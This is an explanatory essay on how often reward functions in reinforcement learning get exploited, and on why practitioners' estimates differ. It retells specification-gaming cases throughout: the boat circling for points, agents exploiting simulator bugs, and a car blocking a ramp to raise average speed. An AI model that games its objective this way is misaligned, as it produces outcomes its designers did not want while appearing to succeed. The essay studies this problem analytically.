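# How often reward functions went wrong in reinforcement learning work: practitioners' estimates and the evidence behind them

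## What is a reward bug, and what would its rate be a rate of?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. Practitioners call the program the agent and call whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot, the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and a rule called the reward function gives that step a number, the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets a positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

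The agent's policy is its rule of behaviour, which fixes the probability of each action in every state. Following a policy from a starting state to the end of an attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions along the way. The sum of the rewards on that trajectory is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

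where τ is the trajectory, R the reward function, and s and a the states and actions. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return of the trajectories that π produces. Training is a search for a policy with a high J(π), and the designer's intentions influence that search only so far as they have made it into R or into the environment. The designer usually has some other measure of success in mind as well, such as mugs in the sink at the end of the day. This is the true task metric, and the reward function may or may not match it.

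A run is one training of one agent from start to finish with fixed settings. Some parts of a run are random, including the starting values of the agent's neural network and the exploratory actions it tries. A number called the random seed determines these. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently, so researchers commonly repeat the training with a few different seeds.

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is a sparse one, which the agent gets only when it achieves the task. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an agent that starts out acting at random may never reach the goal, in which case every trajectory returns zero. Designers therefore often use a shaped reward, which also rewards intermediate progress. In HalfCheetah, a standard test task with a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards, the aim is a running gait and the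 reward is forward speed, so even an accidental stumble forwards earns some reward. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, uses this example to explain why shaped rewards are easier to learn, and adds that they can bias what the agent learns.

### The boat race

The best-known case of such a bias comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as the reward. Most players see the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

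The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

Irpan sketches the sparse alternative, a reward of 1 for finishing under a given time and 0 otherwise, so that circling would earn nothing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats the case as a shaping error, because the points for targets changed which policy was optimal. It notes that shaping carries this risk unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer rates every state in advance and makes each extra reward equal to the change in rating from one state to the next. An agent that goes round in a loop then loses as much extra reward as it gains.

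A reward bug is a mismatch between the reward function and the designer's aim that lets some unwanted behaviour score higher than the wanted behaviour. The CoastRunners score contained one, and because the trained agent found and used it, it was also an exploited reward bug. Researchers more often use the terms "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Knox and colleagues dislike both because, in their view, using them blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

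The case is famous, but it provides little evidence about how often such bugs occur. OpenAI did not report how many agents it trained on CoastRunners, how many seeds it used, or how many of the agents ended up in the lagoon. In the same post, OpenAI says that relying on imperfect but measurable proxies often works well, but it gives no figure for that either.

### Four ways for a run to disappoint

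An agent can behave absurdly without exploiting its reward, because training can get stuck in a poor local optimum, a mediocre behaviour that persists although a better-scoring one exists. Irpan shows a HalfCheetah agent that moves along on its back with its legs in the air. Irpan guesses that the agent learned to fall forward consistently because this scored better than standing still, then found that a burst of force while falling produced a backflip, which scored slightly more. Once it was reliably landing on its back, learning to push itself along from there would have been easier than learning to get up and run. Another of Irpan's agents had to move the tip of a two-part arm to a target. Its random initial settings happened to produce extreme forces at the joints, so the arm began to spin, and the agent never explored enough to stop spinning.

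Other runs fail because of an implementation bug, an error in the learning code or the environment code. Irpan expected to re-implement a published algorithm in two or three weeks, with its first author available to answer questions, but needed six because of several software bugs. Even after Irpan fixed them, three runs out of ten failed on Pendulum, a very simple balancing task. All ten runs used the same code and settings, so the three failed because of their random seeds.

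Knox and colleagues propose distinguishing reward bugs from other failures by comparing returns. They estimate the return of a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour, then the return of the same trajectory changed only as much as needed to remove that behaviour. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. The boat race meets this test, since OpenAI states that circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally. (The boat's 20 percent margin over human players would not have been enough, because those players may not have reached the highest score possible in a normal race.) The HalfCheetah on its back does not meet it, because a robot that ran properly would be faster and earn more. The reward function ranks these two behaviours correctly, so the fault lies in the search.

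The comparison does not distinguish between the other three failures, because in each of them the wanted behaviour would have scored higher but the agent did not reach it. Repeating the run with new seeds can help. If most repeats succeed, the first run was unlucky. If they all get stuck on the same poor behaviour, the cause may be a local optimum or an error in the code, and running a trusted implementation on the same task can help decide which. The categories also overlap, as with the spinning arm, which was stuck in a local optimum because of an unlucky start.

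Observers often cannot tell what went wrong in a run, or whether anything did. Irpan writes that when reinforcement learning code does no better than random, there is no knowing whether the cause is a bug, bad settings or bad luck. An exploited reward bug, by contrast, produces a high reward, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward and looking for a loophole when the two diverge. A team that plots only the reward may take the run for a success, so any count of noticed cases leaves out some that happened.

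Some cases can be classed as both implementation bugs and reward bugs. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, the hiding agents learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it out through the wall, where their opponents could not use it. This was an implementation bug because the physics simulator was at fault, but the unwanted behaviour also scored well, so the comparison of returns would flag it. Krakovna and colleagues count exploited simulator bugs as specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues also include them, but group them separately from cases where the objective itself was wrong. A tally of reward bugs will be higher if it includes these cases.

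As for how the four compare in frequency, Irpan thought reward hacking the exception and poor local optima much more common.

### Reward bugs that no agent finds

A reward function can have a bug that never shows up in training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version of this idea. They call a pair of reward functions, say a proxy and the true reward, hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

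J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if one ranks a policy π′ above a policy π and the other ranks them the opposite way. The definition doesn't involve an agent, so a pair can be hackable before anyone trains anything.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 per room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these options in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, no such reversal exists and the pair is unhackable.

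Hackability is broader than a reward bug as defined above. Under the attic-only proxy, a robot that cleans the whole house also scores 1, which ties for the best score available. No unwanted behaviour scores higher than the wanted one, but the proxy doesn't favour cleaning the house over cleaning only the attic. Skalse and colleagues prove that if one allows every policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy that doesn't score every policy the same is unhackable only when it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. By that standard nearly every practical reward function is faulty, so the rate would be close to 100 percent whatever happened in training and would be a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

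Whether an agent exploits a flaw depends a good deal on the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five of the nine the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in the other four it did not. One of the five concerned cars merging onto a highway. The aim was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The reward function was the same throughout, and its flaw did harm only above a certain network size. (Five out of nine is no estimate of how often ordinary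 reward functions go wrong, since Pan and colleagues built the flaws in on purpose.)

HalfCheetah itself turned out to have a loophole of this sort. Skalse and colleagues recount that, after researchers had used the task for years, a 2021 experiment produced an agent that cartwheeled and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Anyone who had audited HalfCheetah in 2018 by watching trained agents would have seen robots running well or badly, and would probably have judged the reward function sound.

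A reward bug rate could measure at least two things, flaws in reward functions or exploitations of those flaws, and claims about one do not carry over to the other. Dharna and colleagues are describing flaws when they write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

### What the lists record

Most people who know about exploited reward bugs know about them from curated lists, which include only reported cases of exploitation. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, published the most widely used list in April 2018, with about 30 examples merged from several earlier lists. Anyone can propose an addition through an online form, and Krakovna checks whether it fits the definition of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues reported that the list had grown to around 60 examples by April 2020.

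A public copy of the list, a spreadsheet called *Specification Gaming Examples*, has columns for a title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source and whoever passed the example on, with links. It has no column for the number of runs or seeds, and no place to record training runs in which the agent did as intended. The one row for the boat race describes the agent going in a circle but doesn't mention how many agents were trained.

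The spreadsheet's rows also don't correspond to any fixed unit. The hide-and-seek experiment has one row, which covers four different exploits. One of them, running away endlessly with a box, is described as happening "in rare cases", which is about as close as the spreadsheet comes to giving a frequency. A 2018 study of learned rewards in Atari games has three rows, one for each game in which the agent exploited the reward model. Several entries, some from the 1990s, involve evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning.

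The newest collection, by Dharna and colleagues, is smaller and more careful. It has 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved, and an open call for more. It too has no denominator, but it does not need one to document surprising behaviour and draw lessons from it. A list of this kind can show that something happens and what forms it takes. A base rate is the share of all cases of a stated kind in which the event occurs, so calculating one also requires a count of the cases in which it does not.

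### Two hundred runs

Before anyone can make that count, they have to decide what a case is. This is difficult because a designer usually drafts a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches the result, edits the function and trains again. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. Irpan gives a second-hand example in which a researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail, and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail. The researcher then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. This one project included two exploited drafts, an unknown number of runs and, presumably, a better reward function at the end.

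In an invented example, ten projects each try four reward functions and keep the last. They train each function with five seeds, for a total of 200 runs. In three of the projects, one of the early drafts has a reward bug, and the agent exploits it in four of the five seeds. The designers notice and fix the function. One of them finds the behaviour funny enough to send to a curated list.

| What one counts | With an exploited reward bug | Total | Rate |
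| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| Drafts of reward functions | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Projects | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Final reward functions | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| List entries | perhaps 1 | unknown | none |

All of these figures describe the same events. A survey that asked the ten teams whether they had ever seen an agent exploit its reward would get three yeses, but someone who inspected the reward functions published in their ten papers would find no bugs. Knox and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the autonomous driving research they reviewed, where they saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. The figure for drafts also depends on whether the ten final versions are counted, since leaving them out changes it from 3 of 40 to 3 of 30, or 10 percent.

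Converting between the rates also requires knowing how the cases cluster. Suppose 12 of 200 runs across ten projects were exploited, a rate of 6 percent per run. Those 12 could all come from a single project with three bad drafts, in which case 10 percent of projects are affected, or every project could have one or two, in which case all of them are.

The rate per run also depends on the designers' habits. Suppose the same ten teams save computing time by training each early draft with one seed and only the final version with five. They now do 80 runs instead of 200. Each of the three bad drafts gets a single run, with an 80 percent chance that the agent exploits the bug, so the expected number of exploited runs is 2.4, or 3 percent. The rate per run has halved, though the reward functions and the agents are the same. For each bad draft, there is also now a one in five chance that its only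 run looks fine and the team keeps it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, reaches a similar view from more recent material. It advises against pooling published reward-hacking rates into a single figure, and recommends that each report state its unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for what counts as an exploit.

The rate can also be calculated as a share of failed runs, which practitioners may well have in mind when they talk about what usually goes wrong. Suppose that in the original example another 48 of the 200 runs fail because of local optima, code errors or unlucky seeds. Exploited reward bugs then make up 12 of 60 failures, or 20 percent. One developer from these teams could correctly say that reward bugs are a minor cause of failed runs, and another could correctly say that three projects in ten encounter one.

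## What did practitioners say about how often rewards were exploited?

In the February 2018 essay, Irpan made two remarks about frequency that at first seem to contradict each other. After several stories about badly written rewards, Irpan was sick of hearing about paperclip optimisers, imaginary superhuman AIs that wreck the world because someone told them to make paperclips, and saw no need for such speculation when present-day examples "happen all the time". A few paragraphs later, Irpan wrote that reward hacking "is the exception" and that, much more often, the agent ends up in a poor local optimum because it has struck the wrong balance between exploring and repeating what already works.

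Irpan worked on robotics at Google and drew on personal experience, conversations with other researchers and recent papers, mostly from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither remark includes a count. They are compatible because the first is about how often someone in the field comes across an example in anybody's work, while the second compares the causes of bad behaviour in trained agents.

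Reward exploits can be rare even if people hear about them often, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 researchers each do 200 runs a year, 40 percent of the runs disappoint, and one in 50 of those disappoints because the agent exploited its reward. That makes 160 exploited runs a year, or about three a week, so anyone who talks to these researchers regularly will keep hearing new stories. Yet 98 percent of the disappointing runs have some other cause, and fewer than 1 percent of all runs involve an exploit.

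Irpan also used "reward hacking" narrowly, to mean a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind. A dull exploit might not count under this definition, which would make reward hacking rarer without changing how often misspecified rewards cause trouble.

Irpan illustrates misspecified rewards with three published cases and three stories from other researchers. Poor local optima, which Irpan considers much more common, are illustrated with two videos, of the HalfCheetah on its back and the spinning arm. These examples don't establish which problem is more common, so the ranking must come from Irpan's general experience. It counts somewhat in the ranking's favour that it runs against the balance of the examples, since a person who judged only by the stories that came to mind would have ranked the two problems the other way round.

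The essay also repeats a claim Irpan once made on Facebook that when people ask whether reinforcement learning can solve their problem, Irpan tells them it can't and is right at least 70 percent of the time. This figure is a share of the problems people bring to Irpan, not a rate of reward failures. Reward bugs are only one of many reasons for the pessimism, and the essay does not divide the 70 percent among them. Another reason is the amount of data that training needs. One of the best Atari agents of 2017 took the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach human level on the median game, while most people pick these games up in minutes. Irpan also thought that methods designed for a particular problem usually work faster and better.

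### Stories from colleagues and a paper on Lego bricks

One of the three stories from other researchers is about the robot hand that threw its hammer at the nail. In another, a coworker was teaching an agent to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the attempt without a penalty. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to get, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with zero reward. In the third, a friend was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table in place. The agent slammed the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm.

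Irpan admits that these accounts are all second-hand and that there were no videos to check them against, but finds none of them implausible after being "burned by RL too many times". They are evidence that three people Irpan knew or heard at a talk each had at least one project with an exploited reward. Irpan doesn't mention how many people had no such story.

Not all three cases necessarily involve a reward bug. If the agent in the room would have earned a positive total by reaching its goal, the reward function ranked the two behaviours correctly, and the agent was stuck in a local optimum. Irpan's remark that positive reward was "too hard to achieve" suggests this is what happened. The table story belongs with the cases that Dharna and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the environment, and the fix is to secure the table.

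In one published case, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a sparse reward and ordinary starting positions, the agent made no progress on the full task, so they wrote a shaped reward. It gave 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for having it stacked. Between these values, the reward rose smoothly as the arm got closer to each goal.

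While designing the reward, they met "several unexpected failure cases" and name three. In one, the agent grasped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In another, it kept holding the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the third, it flipped the brick over because the designers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Irpan, who retells only this last case, explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick tips over.

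Popov and colleagues report these failures in one sentence and a video. They trained ten agents for each condition in their published experiments, but they do not say how many versions of the reward they tried beforehand or how many of those earlier runs went wrong. Their project would count in any tally of projects that had a reward exploited, even though the final reward worked well and their trained agents stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials.

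The case also shows how hard it can be to distinguish an exploited reward, which Irpan called the exception, from a poor local optimum, which Irpan called the more common case. In the final version of the reward, an attempt lasted 150 steps and holding a brick earned at most 0.5 per step, so an agent that held the brick for the whole attempt could earn at most 75. Agents that stacked reliably averaged over 100. If the faulty draft used similar amounts, an agent that never let go of the brick was in a poor local optimum. So was an agent that flipped the brick, which could earn the grasping reward but not the larger one for stacking. When an agent settles at an intermediate stage like this, a designer could reasonably blame either the reward or the search, and Irpan's ranking depends partly on that choice.

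### Ninety submissions from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected first-hand accounts of such behaviour from digital evolution, a field separate from reinforcement learning. In digital evolution, a computer copies simulated creatures or programs with random changes, and a fitness function scores them to decide which ones reproduce. The fitness function is a close counterpart to the reward function. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

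"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" says that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for is "likely the most common way" in which digital evolution surprises people. This is probably the most direct statement on frequency that any group of practitioners made before 2022. However, it only ranks kinds of surprise, and the paper's anecdotes also include pleasant ones, such as robots that found better solutions than their designers expected and simulated organisms that evolved parasites, much as nature did. Misspecified fitness functions could be the most common surprise and still affect a small share of experiments.

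Estimating frequencies from the collection would give a different result from the editors' ranking. It has 27 headed entries, some with several anecdotes. Only five entries come under misspecified fitness functions, while six are about bugs or loopholes in simulators and hardware, and the other 16 are about results that exceeded expectations or resembled biology. The editors were choosing good stories of several kinds, so they had no reason to keep the proportions they had seen in their own work.

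Several entries describe more than one exploit in the same project. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most results were small creatures that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally evolution produced a tall tower that didn't move. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started out lowest. This time some creatures were long, top-heavy poles that fell over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, physicists working with William Punch wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the search's next results broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

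Rates per run seem to vary just as widely. Krcah's towers appeared only occasionally, but the robots in the video game NERO "consistently evolved" a wiggle that took them up walls they were supposed to walk around, until the developers fixed the bug in the game engine. An average over cases like these would be a poor predictor of the rate in the next project.

Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers get better with experience at predicting what a fitness function will produce, though even experienced researchers sometimes get comical results when they first explore a new simulation. How often a researcher is surprised therefore depends on how often they start something new. The organisers suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, but leave this to future work.

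### People who gave the problem little room

None of the practitioners here wrote that they had trained many agents and rarely seen a reward exploited. The closest thing to such a statement is a lack of attention to the problem in places where one might expect it to be discussed.

Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review their own projects at Google, X, Stanford and Berkeley, in which robots learned to open doors, grasp objects and walk. They discuss a dozen challenges, including unstable training, the need for large amounts of data, delays between sensing and acting, and wear on the hardware. Specifying a reward is also among them, but their main difficulty with it was measuring success in the real world. For a door-opening task, for instance, they needed an extra sensor to tell how far the door had turned.

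The practitioners mention reward exploitation only briefly. They say an agent may exploit a learned reward even when people give feedback throughout training to improve it. They also say shaped rewards are hard to weight. For example, a robot that gets a large reward for being close to a door handle may never learn to back away and approach it from a better angle. They write more about a related problem, in which a robot plans with a learned model of physics and chooses actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. This problem comes from errors in the model and can occur even when the reward is correct.

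Ibarz and colleagues report that a simple reward for walking fast and efficiently was enough to teach a four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk in simulation within two to three hours. But in their discussion of safety, they write that learned gaits may be jerky or use too much energy, which can damage the robot. They could have added reward terms against this, but found it easier to build a smooth rhythm into the controller. If a jerky gait scores better than a smooth one, the reward has a bug. They had no particular reason to call it that, and a reader who searched their article for "reward hacking" would miss it.

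Their choice of rewards may also have protected them. In their grasping project, the reward depended on whether the robot had picked something up, which the robot judged from the position of its gripper and from images taken with and without the object. This gave the robot less opportunity to earn partial credit than the Lego reward did. The trained system succeeded in 96 percent of its grasps on objects it had not seen in training.

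Two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel argued in a reply, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, that newer algorithms had dealt with most of Irpan's complaints, including bad local optima and runs that fail because of an unlucky seed. Tessler used "works" to mean that agents consistently find good solutions whatever the seed. Tessler's list of remaining problems does not include exploited rewards, although one item has the heading "We're Solving The Wrong Objective".

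That item is about a mismatch between how agents are trained and how they are judged, not between the reward function and what the designer wants. Researchers usually judge an agent by its total reward over a fixed number of steps, but train it to maximise a discounted total of the same reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, the agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead. Tessler found that this value worked best for one algorithm on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, while a simulated swimmer needed a longer horizon.

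Tessler worked mainly on standard control tasks, which come with a reward that someone else has written. Irpan says Atari games are popular partly because the goal is to maximise the score, so nobody has to define a reward. A researcher who compares algorithms on such tasks can go for years without writing a reward function, and will have few stories about bad ones. Ready-made rewards can still be exploited, though. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that found an unknown bug in the Atari game Q\*bert and raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million.

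Dario Amodei, who trained the boat race agent with Jack Clark, also thought that the danger depends on the task. Seven months after the post, he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that small changes in a reward very easily lead to big differences in behaviour, and that designers can look at a reward, think they know what it means and be wrong. He said that hand-written goals work well for games like chess and Go, where a program can easily check who has won, but that goals like holding a good conversation are too complicated to write down. He didn't estimate how often rewards go wrong in either case.

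### Testing the testimony

Other writers used stronger words but also gave no counts. Amodei and five co-authors had already predicted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), "many" agents trained on hand-written rewards learn to exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the problem "a practical daily issue". These statements and the earlier ones are about quite different things.

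| Source | Wording | What the statement is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irpan | examples "happen all the time" | cases across the whole field |
| Irpan | "the exception" | causes of bad behaviour in trained agents |
| Popov and colleagues | "several" failure cases | drafts of the reward in one project |
| Lehman and colleagues | "likely the most common" | surprises met over many careers |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | "many" | trained agents, total unknown |
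| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | "daily" | practitioners' working lives |

Memory probably inflates some of these. When OpenAI's post about the boat race came out, Irpan was annoyed by it, because it seemed blindingly obvious that a bad reward leads to strange behaviour. Then Irpan needed an illustration for the essay and found no video more compelling than the boat. Other people have since used it in their presentations. A run whose score stays flat for two days gives nobody anything to show, so people are likely to remember exploits better than ordinary failures. (Some local optima are memorable too. The HalfCheetah on its back is one of Irpan's favourite videos.)

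Retelling makes a few events look like many. The boat race is one experiment, but it appears in OpenAI's post, Amodei's interview, Irpan's essay and Krakovna's list. The details also differ. OpenAI described targets that gave points, Amodei added that they made the boat go faster, and in Irpan's version the boat collects power-ups. These differences don't change the lesson, but they suggest some caution about stories with no written source, such as the one about the table. In June 2018, Irpan added a note asking anyone citing an example from the essay to cite the original paper instead.

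*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly bases its "many" mainly on the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues, which has about 60 examples. That may well be many, but the examples don't show what proportion of reward functions were exploited.

These accounts are also less independent than they look. Amodei helped write both the boat race post and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and then gave the interview. Julian Ibarz read a draft of Irpan's essay, and he and his colleagues later cited the essay when discussing how hard these algorithms are to use. Most of the reinforcement learning accounts come from a few large laboratories where people knew each other's stories. Lehman and colleagues reached a wider group, but everyone in it had chosen to answer a call for surprising anecdotes.

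Other habits lower the numbers. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers tend to treat such behaviour as an obstacle, fix the bug and move on, and that papers by convention report only the final successful experiments. They consider the phenomenon common knowledge among experienced people in their field but almost absent from its literature. Popov and colleagues were unusually open by this standard, though they described their failures in only one sentence.

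Hindsight may also lead practitioners to leave out cases. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they have seen it, and Irpan's first reaction to the boat race may be an example. A designer who forgets a penalty, sees the agent walk out of the room and quickly adds the penalty may remember this as a silly coding mistake. If asked a year later how often an agent has exploited a reward, the designer could honestly leave this case out.

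## What does debugging advice imply about the usual causes of failed training?

Debugging guides are another kind of testimony, and they may be less skewed towards memorable failures. Their writers want to save readers time, so they ought to mention first the causes they have often found. But the order of the checks also depends on how long each one takes. Suppose reading through the code takes ten hours and finds the cause of 60 percent of failures, while watching a video of the agent takes six minutes and finds the cause of 5 percent. It makes sense to watch the video first, even though it finds the cause less often. An author's statement about the usual cause is therefore better evidence than the position of a check in a list.

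### Eight months of debugging

Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes re-implementing a system by OpenAI and DeepMind that learns its reward from people. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent and picks the one that shows more of the behaviour they want. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to predict these choices, and its output becomes the agent's reward. Rahtz's published code, *learning from human preferences*, has three milestones: moving a dot to the middle of a square, playing Pong, and keeping level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. For the first two, the program chose between clips automatically, using the environment's ordinary reward.

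Rahtz pessimistically estimated that this side project would take three months, but it took eight. Other commitments explain part of the overrun, but most of the working time went to debugging. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. The project used 442 hours of GPU time and several thousand hours of CPU time, and cloud computing cost about $850.

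Rahtz lost a couple of months to the worst bug, which was forgetting to normalise the images used to train the reward predictor (rescale them to a standard range). The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so nothing pointed to the error. The clue came when Rahtz gave the agent the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and this helped far more than it should have. Taking the difference removes the constant background, so the improvement suggested that the scale of the images was the problem.

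Rahtz had also misapplied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. As a result, the network processed the two clips in a pair differently. Correcting this broke training completely, although the predictor's accuracy stayed the same. A threading bug went unnoticed for several months because its only symptom was a slight decline in speed. Near the end, Rahtz re-ran three copies of a job that had once solved the moving-dot task and found that the settings worked only one time in three.

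None of these was a mismatch between the reward and the designer's aim. The normalisation bug affected the rewards the agent received, so someone sorting failures by symptom might classify it as a reward problem, but the mistake was in the code. Rahtz mentions what rewards should convey only in an aside to readers who build their own environments, advising them to check that their rewards give the agent the right information to solve the task, which is "easy to mess up".

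### Advice for people implementing algorithms

Achiam (2018) writes in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", meaning that it appears to run normally but the agent never learns the task. According to Achiam, the usual reason is a wrong equation, a calculation over the wrong data, or data going to the wrong place. Achiam tells readers to search hard for bugs before they adjust hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, because "usually it's a bug".

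John Schulman of OpenAI had given similar advice in an August 2017 talk, "The Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Research", which an attendee wrote up as *DeepRLHacks*. Andy Jones's 2021 guide, *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain*, also tells readers to assume they have a bug. Jones recommends probe environments, tiny tasks that each test one part of the code. The simplest has one possible action, lasts one step and always gives a reward of 1. If the agent doesn't learn to predict a return of 1, the fault is in the code that estimates returns. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, from the documentation of the later software library AgileRL, recommends Jones's guide and supplies ready-made probes. Probes are useful because their rewards are too simple to be wrong, but for the same reason they can't reveal a reward bug in the real task.

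| Guide | Causes of failure | Advice on the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahtz | missing normalisation, other code errors, unlucky seeds | check a home-made reward (an aside) |
| Schulman's talk | badly scaled or unusable observations, small batches of data, too little exploration, noise between seeds | simplify it; scale it but do not shift it |
| Achiam | code errors first, then hyperparameters | track it during training; nothing on its design |
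| Jones | code errors first, then scale and settings | adjust its scale |

A count by OpenAI (2017) gives some support to Achiam's "usually". When it introduced Baselines, its library of reference implementations, OpenAI reported that six of ten popular re-implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms had subtle bugs that a community member had found and the author had confirmed. The true number may be higher, since some bugs may not have been found. But this is a rate per codebase, so it doesn't show what share of failed runs code errors caused, and some of the bugs were mild enough that agents could still learn. One of the more serious bugs made the program report higher scores than the agent had achieved, so a code error can also produce an impressive score.

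Rahtz also recommends Schulman's talk and Irpan's essay, and Achiam lists all three as resources, so agreement among the four guides is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

More importantly, Achiam is describing runs in which the agent never learns. An agent that exploits its reward has learned something, and its score goes up. Even if implementation bugs cause nearly all the failures Achiam has in mind, that is little evidence of how often agents exploit their rewards.

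### The scale of a reward and its content

Much of the advice about rewards in these guides concerns their scale. Scale may greatly affect training because the agent's network often has to predict returns, and it learns poorly when they are very large or very small. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1. NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a guide for people training robots, recommends scaling down all the reward weights when prediction errors are large, which "can make a bigger difference than one would think". Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a run that fails because its rewards are too large has a bad setting rather than a reward bug.

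Adding a constant to all rewards, unlike scaling them, can change which policy is best. Adding b to each reward in an attempt lasting T steps changes the return from G to G + bT, which favours long attempts when b is positive and short ones when it is negative. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls, so walking for 100 steps earns 100 and falling after 5 steps earns 5. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes these returns to −100 and −5, making falling the better policy. This is why Schulman advised scaling rewards but not shifting them. NVIDIA similarly warns that when attempts suddenly become very short, the agent may be ending them early to avoid further negative rewards.

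Rahtz's system routinely shifts its predicted rewards so that they average zero. This zero point is arbitrary, because a person's choice between two clips shows which is better but not whether either deserves a positive reward. In a task where the agent can end the attempt early, the placement of zero could change what the agent learns.

Rescaling only one part of a reward changes the reward's content as well as its scale. If a robot's reward is its speed minus w times its effort, the value of w helps determine which gait is best. PyTorch suggests checking whether the agent is favouring one component over the others. Halving w changes what the robot is supposed to do, but a developer might record it as "fixed reward scaling", the same description they might use for halving the entire reward, which only changes a setting.

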